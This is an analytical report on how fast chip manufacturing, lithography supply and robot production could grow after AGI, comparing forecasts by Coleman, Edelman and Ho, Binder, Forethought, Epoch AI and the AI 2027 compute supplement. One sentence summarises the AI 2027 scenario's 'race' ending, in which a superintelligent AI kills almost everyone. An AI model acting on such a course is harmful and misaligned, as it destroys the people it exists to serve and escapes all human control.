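Coleman shared his forecast in *John Coleman's Shortform* on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with people who work on AI safety. He defines AGI as AI that can do all digital office work at ten times human speed. Without AGI, he expects the world's capacity to make chips at 7 nanometres and below to grow by 14 per cent a year, the rate projected by the trade association SEMI. With AGI, he expects it to grow by 16.8 to 18.2 per cent a year over the next two to three years, even if capable humanoid robots arrived at the same time.

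AGI therefore makes the growth rate 20 to 30 per cent higher. After three years, capacity would be 59 to 65 per cent larger than at the start, compared with 48 per cent without AGI. Factories could then produce only 8 to 11 per cent more wafers than without AGI.

Coleman expects AGI to remove most limits on office work. It could design fabs, plan construction and find the causes of defects much faster than people. But fabs would still have to wait for ASML's machines, for full runs of test wafers and for concrete to cure. He adds that a fab's sensors may never record the signal that explains a defect, and that some faults appear only when the fab runs 1,000 wafers a day or after equipment has run for weeks or months.

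Robots would add little, in his view, because leading-edge fabs already run almost without people. Machines carry and process the wafers, while technicians mainly maintain and repair the tools. A humanoid robot that confused two similar seals could cause enormous losses, so fab owners would test robots for months before trusting them. Even perfectly reliable robots might raise output by less than 1 per cent, by reducing scrap.

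This is a good argument about running a fab, but robots could make a bigger difference in building fabs and making the tools that go into them. At first, builders could still hire people for much of that work. But building ten times as many fabs would take far more skilled crews than exist, so robots could then matter a lot.

Coleman also doesn't think a shortage of technicians would limit production for long, because entry-level training can take as little as eight to ten weeks. *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, by Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, instead identifies a shortage of skilled people as the bottleneck over the next decade. If that is right, AGI and robots should help more than Coleman expects, because they could do the work of the missing people.

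Negele and colleagues also allow for a great deal of growth. They conclude that manufacturing capacity alone is unlikely to support more than 10<sup>36</sup> cumulative operations worldwide by 2034. An H100 does about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. If the world's stock of 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 tripled every year until the end of 2034, and every chip ran at full speed, the total would be about 1 per cent of that limit.

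### How well the estimate holds up

Coleman says the 20 to 30 per cent figure is a guess based on his experience in fabs. He is 70 to 80 per cent confident in his account of the bottlenecks, but much less confident about what AGI could do.

He thinks AGI could cut three to six months from the 18 to 38 months it takes to build a fab. If builders kept the same number of sites going at once, they would finish 9 to 50 per cent more fabs a year. His guess falls within this rough range, but the extra fabs would be useful only if their tools arrived too.

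The post gives ASML's output as about 65 EUV machines a quarter (260 a year) in one place and about 65 a year in another. The lower figure is right for 2026.

The 14 per cent baseline also looks low compared with the industry's plans in 2026. Chipmakers had 250 to 300 EUV machines in early 2026. If ASML delivers the machines it intends to build through 2028, that fleet will roughly double in three years, growing by about 25 per cent a year without AGI. Even if ASML stayed at 65 machines a year, the fleet would grow by about 16 per cent a year from 2027 to 2029, close to the lower end of Coleman's forecast with AGI.

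Wafer output may not grow as fast as the fleet. Memory makers are buying many of the machines, newer processes often need more EUV layers per wafer, and SEMI's category includes older 7-nanometre lines that may not expand much. The right baseline is probably somewhere between 14 and 25 per cent, and the choice matters more than Coleman's allowance for AGI:

| Yearly growth without AGI | With Coleman's uplift | Years to tenfold output, without AGI | Years to tenfold output, with AGI |
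|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 16.8–18.2% | 17.6 | 13.8–14.8 |
| 25% | 30–32.5% | 10.3 | 8.2–8.8 |

Computing power can also grow much faster than wafer output. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. In an extreme recent case reported in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, shipments of Google's TPU chips through Broadcom rose by about 65 per cent between the second and third quarters of 2026, while their total computing power doubled because the newer chips were more powerful. This doesn't contradict Coleman, who deliberately leaves chip design out of his forecast.

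Coleman lists several things that would change his mind, including simulations accurate enough to replace test wafers and concrete that reaches full strength in hours. The easiest to check would be AGI helping ASML raise its output from 65 EUV machines a year to more than 200 within two years. This would require growth of about 75 per cent a year, compared with 48 per cent in 2026.

That test is stricter than it needs to be, and the growth of the whole fleet would be a better one. If ASML raised its output by 50 per cent a year after 2026, it would not pass 200 machines a year until the third year, too late for the test. But the fleet would grow from about 340 machines to 800 in those three years, or 33 per cent a year, nearly twice the growth Coleman expects in capacity.

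LessWrong rejected the post under its standard label for work that relies heavily on a language model, and *[New] Rejected Content Section* explains that the site keeps rejected posts apart from the others. Coleman says he used Claude Sonnet 4.5 heavily for research and writing but reviewed every line. The label concerns how he wrote the post, so it is weak evidence against the forecast. However, the post drew no substantive replies, so the forecast has had less criticism than most published work.

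### A year more for each tenfold increase

*Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (Edelman and Ho, 2025) forecasts the computing power of a single AI company. It appeared in *Gradient Updates*, an Epoch AI newsletter in which authors give their own views. Edelman and Ho's best guess is that each tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds about a year to its lead time, which they count from planning an AI model to releasing it.

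A small company can rent chips almost immediately, but a larger one has to buy its own, then build data centres, and eventually pay for new fabs. Edelman and Ho estimate how long each takes:

| Main constraint | The company's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
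| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Substantially upgrading a fab | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

The last row, the new fab, has a large effect on the result. Buying chips takes half a year at around $170 million, the geometric midpoint of its range, and upgrading a fab takes two years at $30 billion. Between those two points, each tenfold increase in spending adds about eight months. Including the new fab raises that average to about 15 months.

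TSMC's first Arizona fab took between four and five years, but an experienced company in Taiwan could have a proven process in production in a little over two and a half years. Using that time in the last row brings the average back to eight months. Edelman and Ho seem unsure of the figure, since they write in their conclusion that the increase could plausibly be "4 months instead of 8 months".

Data centres can also take less time than the table shows. The AI company xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, though Edelman and Ho consider one to two years typical. Very large ones can exceed the table's times. Meta expects to finish its Hyperion site in late 2029 or 2030, four to five years after starting the project.

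### What happens if investors don't wait

Edelman and Ho estimate that OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of computing power in 2025. If that kept growing by a factor of 2.2 each year, the company would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. They expect longer lead times to delay this until around 2035.

Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is a 67-fold increase, or about 1.8 tenfold steps, so the lead time would be 1.8 years longer at the end than at the start. A single delay of that length would push the cluster back only to about 2032, so a 2035 date requires multiple delays that accumulate.

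They add up if investors wait to see the returns on one expansion before paying for the next. At 2.2 times a year, the 67-fold increase takes about 5.3 yearly rounds of investment. The extra wait grows from nothing in the first round to 1.8 years in the last, an average of 0.9 years. Over 5.3 rounds, this comes to almost five years, which matches the delay in the forecast. The table repeats the calculation with shorter lead times:

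| Extra lead time per tenfold increase | Total delay if investors wait each time | Delay if they keep ordering on the original schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 4.9 years | 1.8 years |
| 8 months | 3.2 years | 1.2 years |
| 4 months | 1.6 years | 0.6 years |

A company that foresaw the longer lead times and could afford to order earlier would avoid even the delays in the last column.

Edelman and Ho have good reasons to expect investors to be cautious. A thousandfold expansion would cost at least a thousand times as much, and the returns are uncertain. When Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers didn't believe the plan was realistic. Investors would lose far less on a failed expansion if they expanded tenfold first and checked the results.

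But investors can learn about returns before a new cluster is finished, because existing clusters already earn money. You and Bye (2026) report in *An update on AI’s most important number* that OpenAI's yearly revenue rate rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later. Anthropic's grew from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, then more than tripled in one quarter. With results like these, investors can approve the next project before the last one is built.

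In 2026, many buyers did commit early. The industry's capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year by May, according to Epoch AI. That total covers every company, so nobody yet had the trillion-dollar cluster in the forecast. Customers also booked ASML's output into 2027 and offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines.

Suppliers did wait in the way Edelman and Ho describe. Memory makers and TSMC were slow to expand, even though the AI companies wanted to move faster.

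It is too early to test the forecast against actual growth. By the end of 2026, a company delayed as forecast would have only about 15 per cent less computing power than one that stayed on the original trend. Estimates of companies' computing power aren't precise enough to show such a small gap reliably.

AI companies can also still take a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI computing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If they took all of it, they would have three to five times as much. Fab lead times would limit them directly only after that.

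Edelman and Ho accept that robots could speed up construction and that AI could improve project design, but they call this very speculative. They also mention that a government could pay for a huge project up front, or that builders could apply for permits before the funding was ready, but they still expect lead times to slow growth.

AGI would weaken the financial part of their argument most. Investors wait because they don't know what more computing power will earn. If AI could already do almost any office job, they would have much less doubt about the value of computing power, though competition could still push profits down. The remaining constraint would mostly be the physical lead time, which delays each order but doesn't make anyone wait to place the next one.

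### Three years and ten years after AGI

A fab ordered on the day AGI arrived would make few chips within three years, even in Taiwan. Robots could shorten construction, but *The industrial explosion*, an essay on robots that build more robots, estimates that making millions of them would take years, even with a perfected design.

Coleman is therefore probably right that AGI would add little to wafer output during those three years, although growth could be well above 18 per cent a year if enough fabs and machines were already on order. Edelman and Ho's table supports the same delay for new fabs. It is weaker evidence that AI companies would slow down right away, since they could still get better chips and a larger share of the supply.

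Growth over the following decade depends on how quickly the industry could expand once the first new factories opened. Coleman asks about the next decade but gives growth rates only for two to three years. If capacity grew by 18.2 per cent a year, it would be 5.3 times as large after ten years. If it grew at that rate for three years and then doubled every two years, it would be about 19 times as large, and if it doubled every year after the third, more than 200 times. We can't tell from his reasons for a slow start which of these is most likely, because a month of curing concrete delays every fab but doesn't limit how many fabs builders can start at the same time.

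Edelman and Ho's rule also becomes less reliable at that scale, because their table ends with a single new fab. Ten fabs wouldn't necessarily take a year longer than one if builders can work on them at the same time. They would take longer if ASML first had to build another factory, or if Zeiss had to build one to make the mirrors. But the supply chain has a limited number of layers, so the lead time can't keep growing by a year with every tenfold increase forever.

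## Two models of a fully automated economy

Two lines of work estimate how fast output could grow once the first new factories opened, a question that neither Coleman nor Edelman and Ho settle. Both assume full automation, in which AI and robots do all cognitive and physical work, including building and running factories. Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, has modelled the whole American economy. The research organisation Forethought has made rougher estimates of how fast robots and chips could multiply. Both conclude that physical capital could double about once a year, but neither models the supply of lithography machines.

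### What a delay does to growth

Suppose that one unit of capacity is a complete set of factories, machines and robots. Each unit can make *r* new units a year, and each new unit takes *L* years to enter service. If capacity grows at a steady rate *g*, the units that enter service today are ones that builders started *L* years ago. Capacity was smaller then by a factor of exp(−*gL*), so there was less of it to do the building. The growth rate therefore satisfies:

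**g = r × exp(−gL)**

The doubling time is 0.69 divided by *g*. The table uses an *r* of 1, which means that capacity can build an equal amount of new capacity in a year. The last two columns assume that nothing is under construction at the start.

| Lead time *L* (years) | Doubling time in steady growth | First doubling | Tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 years | 0.7 years | 2.3 years |
| 1 | 1.2 years | 2 years | 4.9 years |
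| 2 | 1.6 years | 3 years | 6.8 years |
| 3 | 2.0 years | 4 years | 8.6 years |

A three-year lead time slows steady growth, but output still doubles every two years. The delay slows growth far more at the beginning, when nothing new enters service for three years and the first doubling takes four.

During steady growth, higher productivity can make up for a long lead time. With *L* fixed at three years, the doubling time is 2.0 years when *r* is 1, about 1.5 years when *r* is 2, and 1.1 years when *r* is 4. The first new unit takes three years in every case.

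*r* is hard to estimate because it depends on what every industry needs from every other. Nobody can calculate it from TSMC's output, because a fab makes chips and can't make another fab.

### Binder's input-output model

Binder's series, *The AI industrial explosion*, uses the US government's 2017 tables of what each industry buys from the others, in a version that covers 398 industries. It combines them with data on how much equipment and how many buildings each industry has and how fast they wear out. Binder then assumes that robots and AI replace every worker and that production methods otherwise stay the same.

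Every industry's output has to cover three uses: materials that other industries use up, replacements for worn-out capital, and new capital. If all industries grow at the same rate *g*, this gives:

**x = Ax + Dx + gKx**

Here *x* lists the output of each industry, *A* the materials used up per dollar of output, *D* the replacements and *K* the capital each industry needs. A computer searches for the mix of industries that allows the highest *g*. In a made-up economy with one industry, each dollar of output might use up 50 cents of materials and 10 cents of replacements, and take 65 cents of capital to produce. That leaves 40 cents to invest, so *g* is 0.40 ÷ 0.65, or about 0.6 a year.

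The table shows Binder's doubling times as he adds each complication. "Emergency" means plants run around the clock with realistic stops for maintenance, and in the last column they never stop.

| | Current working hours | Emergency | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Paying for robots and computing | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
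| Construction lags | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Binder thinks an automated economy would probably run somewhere between the last two columns. His headline figure of a doubling in about a year therefore assumes that nearly all output goes back into growth. At that growth rate, the mix of industries would also be very different from today's. Construction rises from 4.7 to 19.5 per cent of output and machinery from 1.1 to 17.1 per cent, while most consumer goods and services shrink to almost nothing.

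Most raw materials do little to limit growth. The growth rate barely changes even if copper, nickel, lead and zinc become two to three times as capital-intensive to mine, and iron one and a half times. Oil is the exception, because building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil. An economy that ran entirely on nuclear power, or on solar power with batteries, would take about a year and a half to double at emergency hours, before accounting for lags.

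These results concern what is physically possible with 2017 methods. Vasco Grilo, who reposted Forethought's interview with Binder, commented that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is.

### How the model treats lags and computers

A good that takes *L* years to enter service has to be made for an economy that will be exp(*gL*) times as large by then. Binder therefore multiplies the capital that industries need by exp(*gL*) and solves for the growth rate *g* again. Faster growth raises the capital needed, which in turn slows growth, so he repeats the calculation until the growth rate he puts in matches the one he gets out.

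He uses only two lags, one for structures and one for everything else. At emergency hours, with robots and computing paid for, they give these doubling times:

| Lag for structures | Equipment lag of 0.1 years | Equipment lag of 0.5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.0 years | 1.1 years |
| 1 year | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 2 years | 1.4 | 1.5 |

The lags are shorter than the construction times because builders spend the money gradually, from the concrete at the start to the last fittings just before opening. On average, the money is spent about half the construction time before the project opens, so a fab that takes two years to build would count as a lag of one year. This is a fair way to measure the economic loss from delay, but the fab still produces nothing for two years.

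For the table of results above, Binder assumes six months for structures and one month for equipment. One month is a reasonable average for transporting and installing equipment, but it is too short for an EUV machine, which a chipmaker may have to order 18 months before delivery.

The model treats computing as a separate industry and adds a new one for robot bodies. Factories buy their robots but rent computing from data-centre operators. An operator pays about $425,000 for a server with eight AI chips, including its share of the building, cooling, power supply and network. About half of a data centre's capital is semiconductors. Binder's central assumption is that one server can replace more than a hundred workers, so data centres make up just 0.5 per cent of output in the fastest-growing economy.

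Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, also tries a pessimistic case in which robots cost ten times as much and replacing a worker takes ten times as much computing. At emergency hours, before accounting for mining costs and lags, the doubling time rises from 0.9 to 1.5 years. Binder writes that a tenfold cost increase wouldn't significantly affect the growth rate. This seems inconsistent with his own table, where the rate falls by more than 40 per cent, although doubling every 1.5 years would still be far faster than any economy has ever grown.

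All of this measures how much of the economy's effort goes into making chips, but not whether chipmakers could expand as fast as other industries.

### Getting from today's economy to the fastest one

The American economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machines to double in a year. In the second part of his series, Binder models the change from today's mix of industries to the mix that would grow fastest. To keep the calculation manageable, he merges the industries into 71 sectors. He uses a computer to plan investment in each sector, requiring that people consume no less than they do now.

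Machinery and metals double within months, because they start small and the plan can take their output away from other uses. Energy is much slower. It is already a large part of the economy, and power plants need a lot of capital. Binder treats energy as the best single measure of the economy's size, since everything else depends on it, and finds that its output can't double within the first two years, even if the economy reinvests everything it can spare. It could double within about four. The table shows how much this depends on lags, with emergency hours and full reinvestment:

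| Lag in every sector | Energy output doubles after | Doubles again after another |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 years | 1.4 years |
| 6 months | 4.1 | 1.9 |
| 1 year | 5.6 | 2.2 |

A one-year lag lengthens the first doubling by more than three years and the next by less than one. In the simple equation, too, delay mostly affects the start.

Reinvesting less slows growth surprisingly little. With a six-month lag, investing half of output lengthens the first doubling from 4.1 to 4.3 years. Investing more than about 70 per cent brings no further gain, because the industries that make capital goods can't use the money any faster.

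According to Binder, the real transition might take longer than modeled because investors and builders might need time to get started. It might also be shorter, since companies will probably have shifted a lot of production towards automation before AGI arrives.

### Forethought's robots and feedback loops

*The industrial explosion* predicts that AI will first raise physical output by directing human workers, before robots are ready. Forethought estimates that better instructions could double each worker's output, better management could triple each firm's, and office workers moving into manual jobs could double the number of manual workers, for a total gain of about ten times. People can work only so efficiently, so this gain happens once, and further growth needs robots that build robots.

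To estimate how fast the robots could multiply, Forethought's essay compares the output of American manufacturing with the capital it uses. In 2022, manufacturing produced about $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of factories and equipment (the essay mistakenly prints billions). At that rate, manufacturing would need about two years to make as much capital as it has. The essay then assumes that AI could make the same equipment two to four times as productive, which gives a doubling time of a year or less.

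The delay equation provides a check on this estimate. Dividing 2.6 by 5.4 gives an *r* of 0.48. If every new factory immediately began producing more capital, capital would double in 1.4 years instead of two. A one-year lead time brings the doubling time back to two years. Doubling productivity then reduces it to about a year and a quarter, so Forethought's figure of roughly a year is plausible but slightly optimistic unless construction also gets faster.

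A second estimate is based on how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. Forethought assumes that a robot costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year, because it works day and night and AI directs it well, so it would pay for itself in five months. New factories and hurried construction would make the robots more expensive and raise the estimate to one or two years, but free AI labour in design and management might lower it to about one year.

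The main text estimates a doubling time "on the order of a year", but the appendix estimates "a few years". Either would be much faster than the most recent doubling in the number of robots, which took six years. Growth should then speed up as robots get cheaper to make. Based on other industries, Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate itself doubles. Forethought warns that a single type of capital that doesn't get cheaper as quickly could hold back everything else.

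Chips get more attention from Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, also from Forethought. They describe three ways in which AI could help make more capable AI:

| Feedback loop | What AI improves | Delay in each round | Chance that the loop speeds up by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms and training | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% |
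| Chip technology | Computing power of each chip | Many months | 65% |
| Chip production | Number of chips | Years to build new fabs | 80% |

A loop speeds up if doubling what goes into it more than doubles what comes out. Software has the shortest delay, but each improvement makes the next one harder to find. In chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as many fabs, or more if the robots also improve with practice. Davidson and colleagues say their percentages are very rough.

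The 80 per cent figure is about whether growth would eventually speed up, not how soon. In one scenario they find fairly plausible, software and chip design don't bring enough progress by themselves. AI progress then continues at about its 2020–2024 pace at first, because new fabs take years to build, and becomes extremely fast only later. They estimate that the energy available on Earth could support about 100,000 times as much chip production, so there is also a lot of room for growth in that scenario.

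### Comparing the robot forecasts with real factories

Robot makers already publish enough data to test whether yearly doublings could start soon after AGI. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, assumes that people run the factories and largely leaves out robots building robots. Its results are therefore closer to a lower limit on what full automation could do.

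The world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and output was doubling every six months. Denain and Rivière don't trust this trend, since most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. Industrial robot arms are a more mature product. The world made 570,000 of them in 2025, and their output doubles about every eight years.

Wartime production gives some indication of what sudden demand could do. American fighter plane production grew by a factor of 1.25 a year before the Second World War effort and 2.8 a year during it. In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth factor was multiplied by 1.4 to 2.2. A similar shock could make the output of mature types of robot double every 10 to 16 months. Building an industry almost from nothing was harder. The United States needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry, even with wartime money.

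Factories set the first delay. Chinese companies can build a robot factory in six to nine months, while a new one takes two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest parts are precision gears called reducers, which let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. A simple humanoid needs six of one type, and the world makes about three million of those a year:

3,000,000 ÷ 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year

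That is about 30 times what companies made in 2025, and gear makers could expand. Denain and Rivière think that if demand surged at the end of 2027, yearly output of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids by the end of 2030 would be clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million would be plausible.

Binder's model has more than 20 million robots around the fourth year. If yearly output reached 5 to 10 million after three years and then doubled in the fourth, the total would be between 10 and 20 million. His model's early growth is therefore a little fast but believable, given that Denain and Rivière leave out robots that help make robots.

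This is decent support for robots doubling every year, but much weaker support for chips doing so. Denain and Rivière distinguish precision reducers, the gears used in robot joints, from semiconductors because gear makers work to micrometres instead of nanometres and don't need cleanrooms.

### The dispute over chips

A commenter on Binder's first essay had expected leading-edge chips to be the main obstacle to doubling physical capital every year. The commenter still thought growth would probably be quite fast, but wanted someone to analyse the bottleneck.

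Binder, who posts as djbinder, answered that he didn't see how chips could be the bottleneck in an economy already optimised for growth. He argued that chips make up only a small part of its physical capital, even on pessimistic assumptions about cost, and that producing more at once can compensate for longer lead times. He added that he hadn't investigated in detail and might have missed a bottleneck hidden within a larger sector. The commenter wasn't persuaded, and thought everything depends on whether a huge increase in spending can expand a very complex industry with long lead times. They suggested that the shortage might come after the economy's fourth doubling rather than its first.

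Binder's answer is right about steady growth. Suppose that 99 per cent of an economy's capital has a lag of three months, that the remaining 1 per cent has a lag of five years, and that growth without any lags would be 0.79 a year:

**g × [0.99 × exp(0.25g) + 0.01 × exp(5g)] = 0.79**

This economy doubles every 1.2 years, compared with every 1.0 years if all of its capital had the shorter lag. It sustains this growth by having a lot of the slow-to-build equipment under construction at once. For example, if everything has to double every year and fabs take three years to build, seven fabs must be under construction for every one in operation. The economy can do this if fabs are a small part of it.

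But the calculation assumes that someone can start building all those fabs and their tools. A small cost share doesn't show that this is possible. EUV machines account for only about 2 per cent of the cost of new AI computing capacity, yet customers can't get enough of them.

How much a shortage would matter depends on whether other things can replace chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses a standard formula for combining two inputs. The essay applies it to software research, but it works equally well for chips and all other capital:

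**output = [0.01 × chips<sup>ρ</sup> + 0.99 × other capital<sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup>**

Both inputs start at 1, so chips have a cost share of 1 per cent. A negative *ρ* means that production requires both inputs. If the supply of chips never grows and other capital grows without limit, output can rise at most a hundredfold when *ρ* is −1 and about threefold when *ρ* is −4. The cost share is the same in both cases, so we can't use it to judge which value is closer to the truth.

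Binder uses a similar argument about tasks that only people can do. If people still have to handle one task in 20, he writes, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because workers from the other 19 tasks could switch to that one. A tractor factory can't switch to polishing EUV mirrors the way workers can retrain for a new task.

The commenter's guess about the fourth doubling is also worth taking seriously. Four doublings would make the economy 16 times as large. Suppose there is initially enough computing power to run an automated economy of that size, and that computing power then doubles every two years while everything else doubles every year. The spare computing power would last eight years, by which time the economy would have grown 256-fold. After that, the economy could grow only as fast as its computing power. With no spare computing power at the start, chips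 would limit growth immediately.

Better technology would postpone the shortage. Binder freezes technology to keep his estimate conservative, but this also fixes the amount of computing an automated worker needs. If better software halved that amount every year, the number of AI workers could double every year without any new chips. He mentions this effect in his reply, saying that very inefficient AI would slow growth, but probably not for long.

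Davidson and colleagues give two reasons why the slowest part of a loop need not set its pace. AI progress in the faster parts will lead to inventions that shorten the slower ones, and the slower parts often contribute little of the progress. Their examples of the second reason come from software and chip technology. That reason applies less well to chip production, because every leading-edge wafer has to go through an EUV machine, however small a part of the cost that is. Whether lithography sets the pace therefore depends almost entirely on how much AI could shorten its lead times.

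### Lithography as its own sector

Binder's data could easily hide a lithography bottleneck. The tables describe 2017, before chipmakers used EUV machines in volume production. They cover American industries, while ASML assembles its machines in the Netherlands with German mirrors. Even the version with 398 industries has figures for capital per dollar of output for only about 70 broader groups, so chipmaking has the same capital needs as electronics in general. In the 71-sector version, a dollar of farm machinery and a dollar of lithography equipment are almost interchangeable.

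Binder expects to be able to separate out chips easily. Adding another row to the tables would be a good start, but lithography needs more than that:

| | Binder's model | A model with lithography |
|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Dollars of output | Machines, mirrors and wafers |
| Starting point | American industry in 2017 | The world's EUV fleet and ASML's yearly output |
| Lead times | One for structures, one for everything else | Separate ones for part factories, machines, fabs and ramps |
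| What limits expansion | Capacity and supplies | The same, plus how quickly specialised makers can add working capacity |
| Computing per automated worker | Fixed | Falls as chips and software improve |

The limit on specialised makers is the hardest to estimate. In Binder's model, a sector can grow by any amount if other sectors can supply its machines and materials. A real mirror maker also needs rare equipment and skills. Full automation might supply the skills, which Negele and colleagues consider the main limit, but the equipment would still have to be built.

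The lead times also add up along the supply chain. Suppose that AGI arrives at the start of 2028, when ASML plans to make about 110 EUV machines a year, and that builders immediately start on the factories that ASML and all its suppliers would need to make ten times as many. The factories might take two and a half years, the first extra machines another year, and installation six months. The first wafers would then take about five months to become finished processors. The programme would therefore produce no additional chips for almost four and a half years.

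After that, ASML could ship 1,100 machines a year, more than the fleet at the time, so lithography capacity would more than double within a year, faster than the rest of Binder's economy. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that every new factory works as soon as it opens and that builders can get all its equipment in time. If they first had to build factories to make the mirror-polishing machines, the wait could easily be two years longer.

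A useful model would therefore have to trace the chain back to equipment that ordinary machine shops could make. Full automation could shorten each step, but the initial wait would depend mainly on how many steps had to happen one after another.

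## The AI 2027 scenario checked against chip supply

AI 2027 is a scenario published in April 2025 whose lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. In the scenario, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and is superintelligent by December, meaning much better than people at every cognitive task. From early 2028 it directs the rapid building of robots and factories. The scenario ends either with AI killing almost everyone in mid-2030 (the "race" ending) or with people staying in control (the "slowdown" ending).

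### The forecast to the end of 2027

The scenario's hardware figures come from a supplement, *Compute Forecast*, in which Dean (2025) predicted that the world's stock of AI computing power would grow from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027, or by a factor of about 2.25 a year. Dean expected the total silicon area of AI chips produced each year to grow by a factor of 1.65 a year, and the computing power per unit of area by a factor of 1.35.

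| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips made, in H100-sized pieces (millions) | 5.5 | 9 | 16 | 25 |
| Computing power of each piece (H100 = 1) | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| Output (million H100-equivalents) | 5 | 11 | 25 | 60 |
| Stock at year's end (million H100-equivalents) | 8.5 | 18 | 40 | 100 |

The leading AI company's share of the stock rises from about 5 per cent to between 15 and 20 per cent, so its own computing power grows about 40-fold.

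Dean expected packaging and HBM to limit chip production first. Manufacturers could double their capacity for both each year, but newer designs are harder to make, so Dean lowered the growth estimate to 1.65 times a year. Wafers looked plentiful, as Dean estimated that TSMC made about 2.5 million at 3 and 5 nanometres in 2023, each with room for 28 working H100-sized chips, and that AI used only 3 per cent of them. Dean thought wafers would become the limit after 2027 and slow the growth in chip production to about 1.25 times a year.

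These figures fit the identity from the start of the report, in which output equals wafers times AI's share times computing power per wafer. The table uses Dean's assumption that wafer capacity grows by 15 per cent a year.

| | 2024 | 2027 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers at 3 and 5 nanometres | 2.9 million | 4.4 million | 1.5 times |
| AI's share | 7% | 20% | 3.0 times |
| H100-equivalents per wafer | 25 | 67 | 2.7 times |
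| Output (H100-equivalents) | 5 million | 60 million | 12 times |

Most of the forecast growth in computing comes from AI's larger share of wafers and from better chips. New fabs contribute the least, and the growth would be possible without them. If TSMC had added no capacity after 2023, AI would need 36 per cent of the company's wafers in 2027.

The AI 2027 forecast would be hard to meet if it needed fabs that nobody had started building by 2025. A processor finished in December 2027 has to start as a bare wafer between May and July of that year, and a fab takes about two years to build even in Taiwan.

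Dean probably underestimated how many wafers AI needs, though. The forecast has AI data centres drawing 33 gigawatts more power in 2027 than in 2026. At Patel's rate of about 61,000 logic wafers per gigawatt, the chips for that would take 2 million wafers, more than twice Dean's figure and almost half of TSMC's supply. Part of the difference is probably that Dean doesn't count host processors and networking chips. There are enough EUV machines, since 33 gigawatts would need about 115 of the roughly 340 in place at the start of 2027. But AI's demand would leave far fewer wafers for phones and computers, which helps explain why TSMC ran short of 3-nanometre wafers in 2026, earlier than Dean expected.

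### What happened in 2025 and 2026

Dean's forecast for 2025 was close to what Epoch AI later estimated, and so was each part of it:

| 2025 | Dean's forecast | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers at 3 to 5 nanometres | 3.3 million | 3.2–3.5 million |
| AI's share | 10% | 10–12% |
| H100-equivalents per wafer | 34 | A little over 30 |
| Output (H100-equivalents) | 11 million | 13 million |
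| Stock at year's end (H100-equivalents) | 18 million | 20 million |

The two sets of figures use nearly the same unit. According to its *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Epoch AI compares chips by their rated 8-bit speed. Dean multiplies speed by the number of bits, which gives most chips the same ratio to an H100.

The 2025 forecast is a fairly easy test, because Dean wrote in April 2025, when manufacturers had already planned most of that year's production. The forecast for 2026 was harder, and it looks too low. If output grew 2.5-fold in 2026, in line with Epoch AI's trend, companies made about 32 million H100-equivalents that year rather than the 25 million Dean forecast, and the total stock reached about 52 million by the end of the year rather than 40 million. Epoch AI expects 23 million of 2026 production from NVIDIA alone.

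Better chips may explain much of the extra output. Alderson, in *Are we dismissing AI spend before the 6x lands?*, reports Morgan Stanley's estimates that TSMC's customers will take 1 million CoWoS wafers in 2026, up from 370,000 in 2024. That 2.7-fold rise matches growth of 1.65 times a year. Later estimates for 2026 are higher, however, so packaging may also have grown faster than forecast.

The world is therefore likely to reach 100 million H100-equivalents at about the time Dean predicted, or sooner. If output stayed at 32 million in 2027, the stock would end the year at 84 million. If output instead grew by a factor of 2.5 again, the stock would pass 100 million in the third quarter.

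Computing power has also become concentrated in leading companies about as fast as Dean expected. The forecast gives the leading company 9 per cent of the world's stock around the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the chips then running, or 1.6 to 2.4 million H100-equivalents. AI 2027 gives its fictional leader, OpenBrain, a little more, at 2.5 million in late 2025.

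### An earlier forecast, from 2024

Dean was more accurate than several earlier forecasters. In a 2024 study of whether AI training could keep growing until 2030, Epoch AI projected that production of AI chips would grow by 30 to 100 per cent a year. It expected production of leading-edge wafers to grow by only 5 to 20 per cent a year, with about a fifth of those wafers going to data-centre AI chips.

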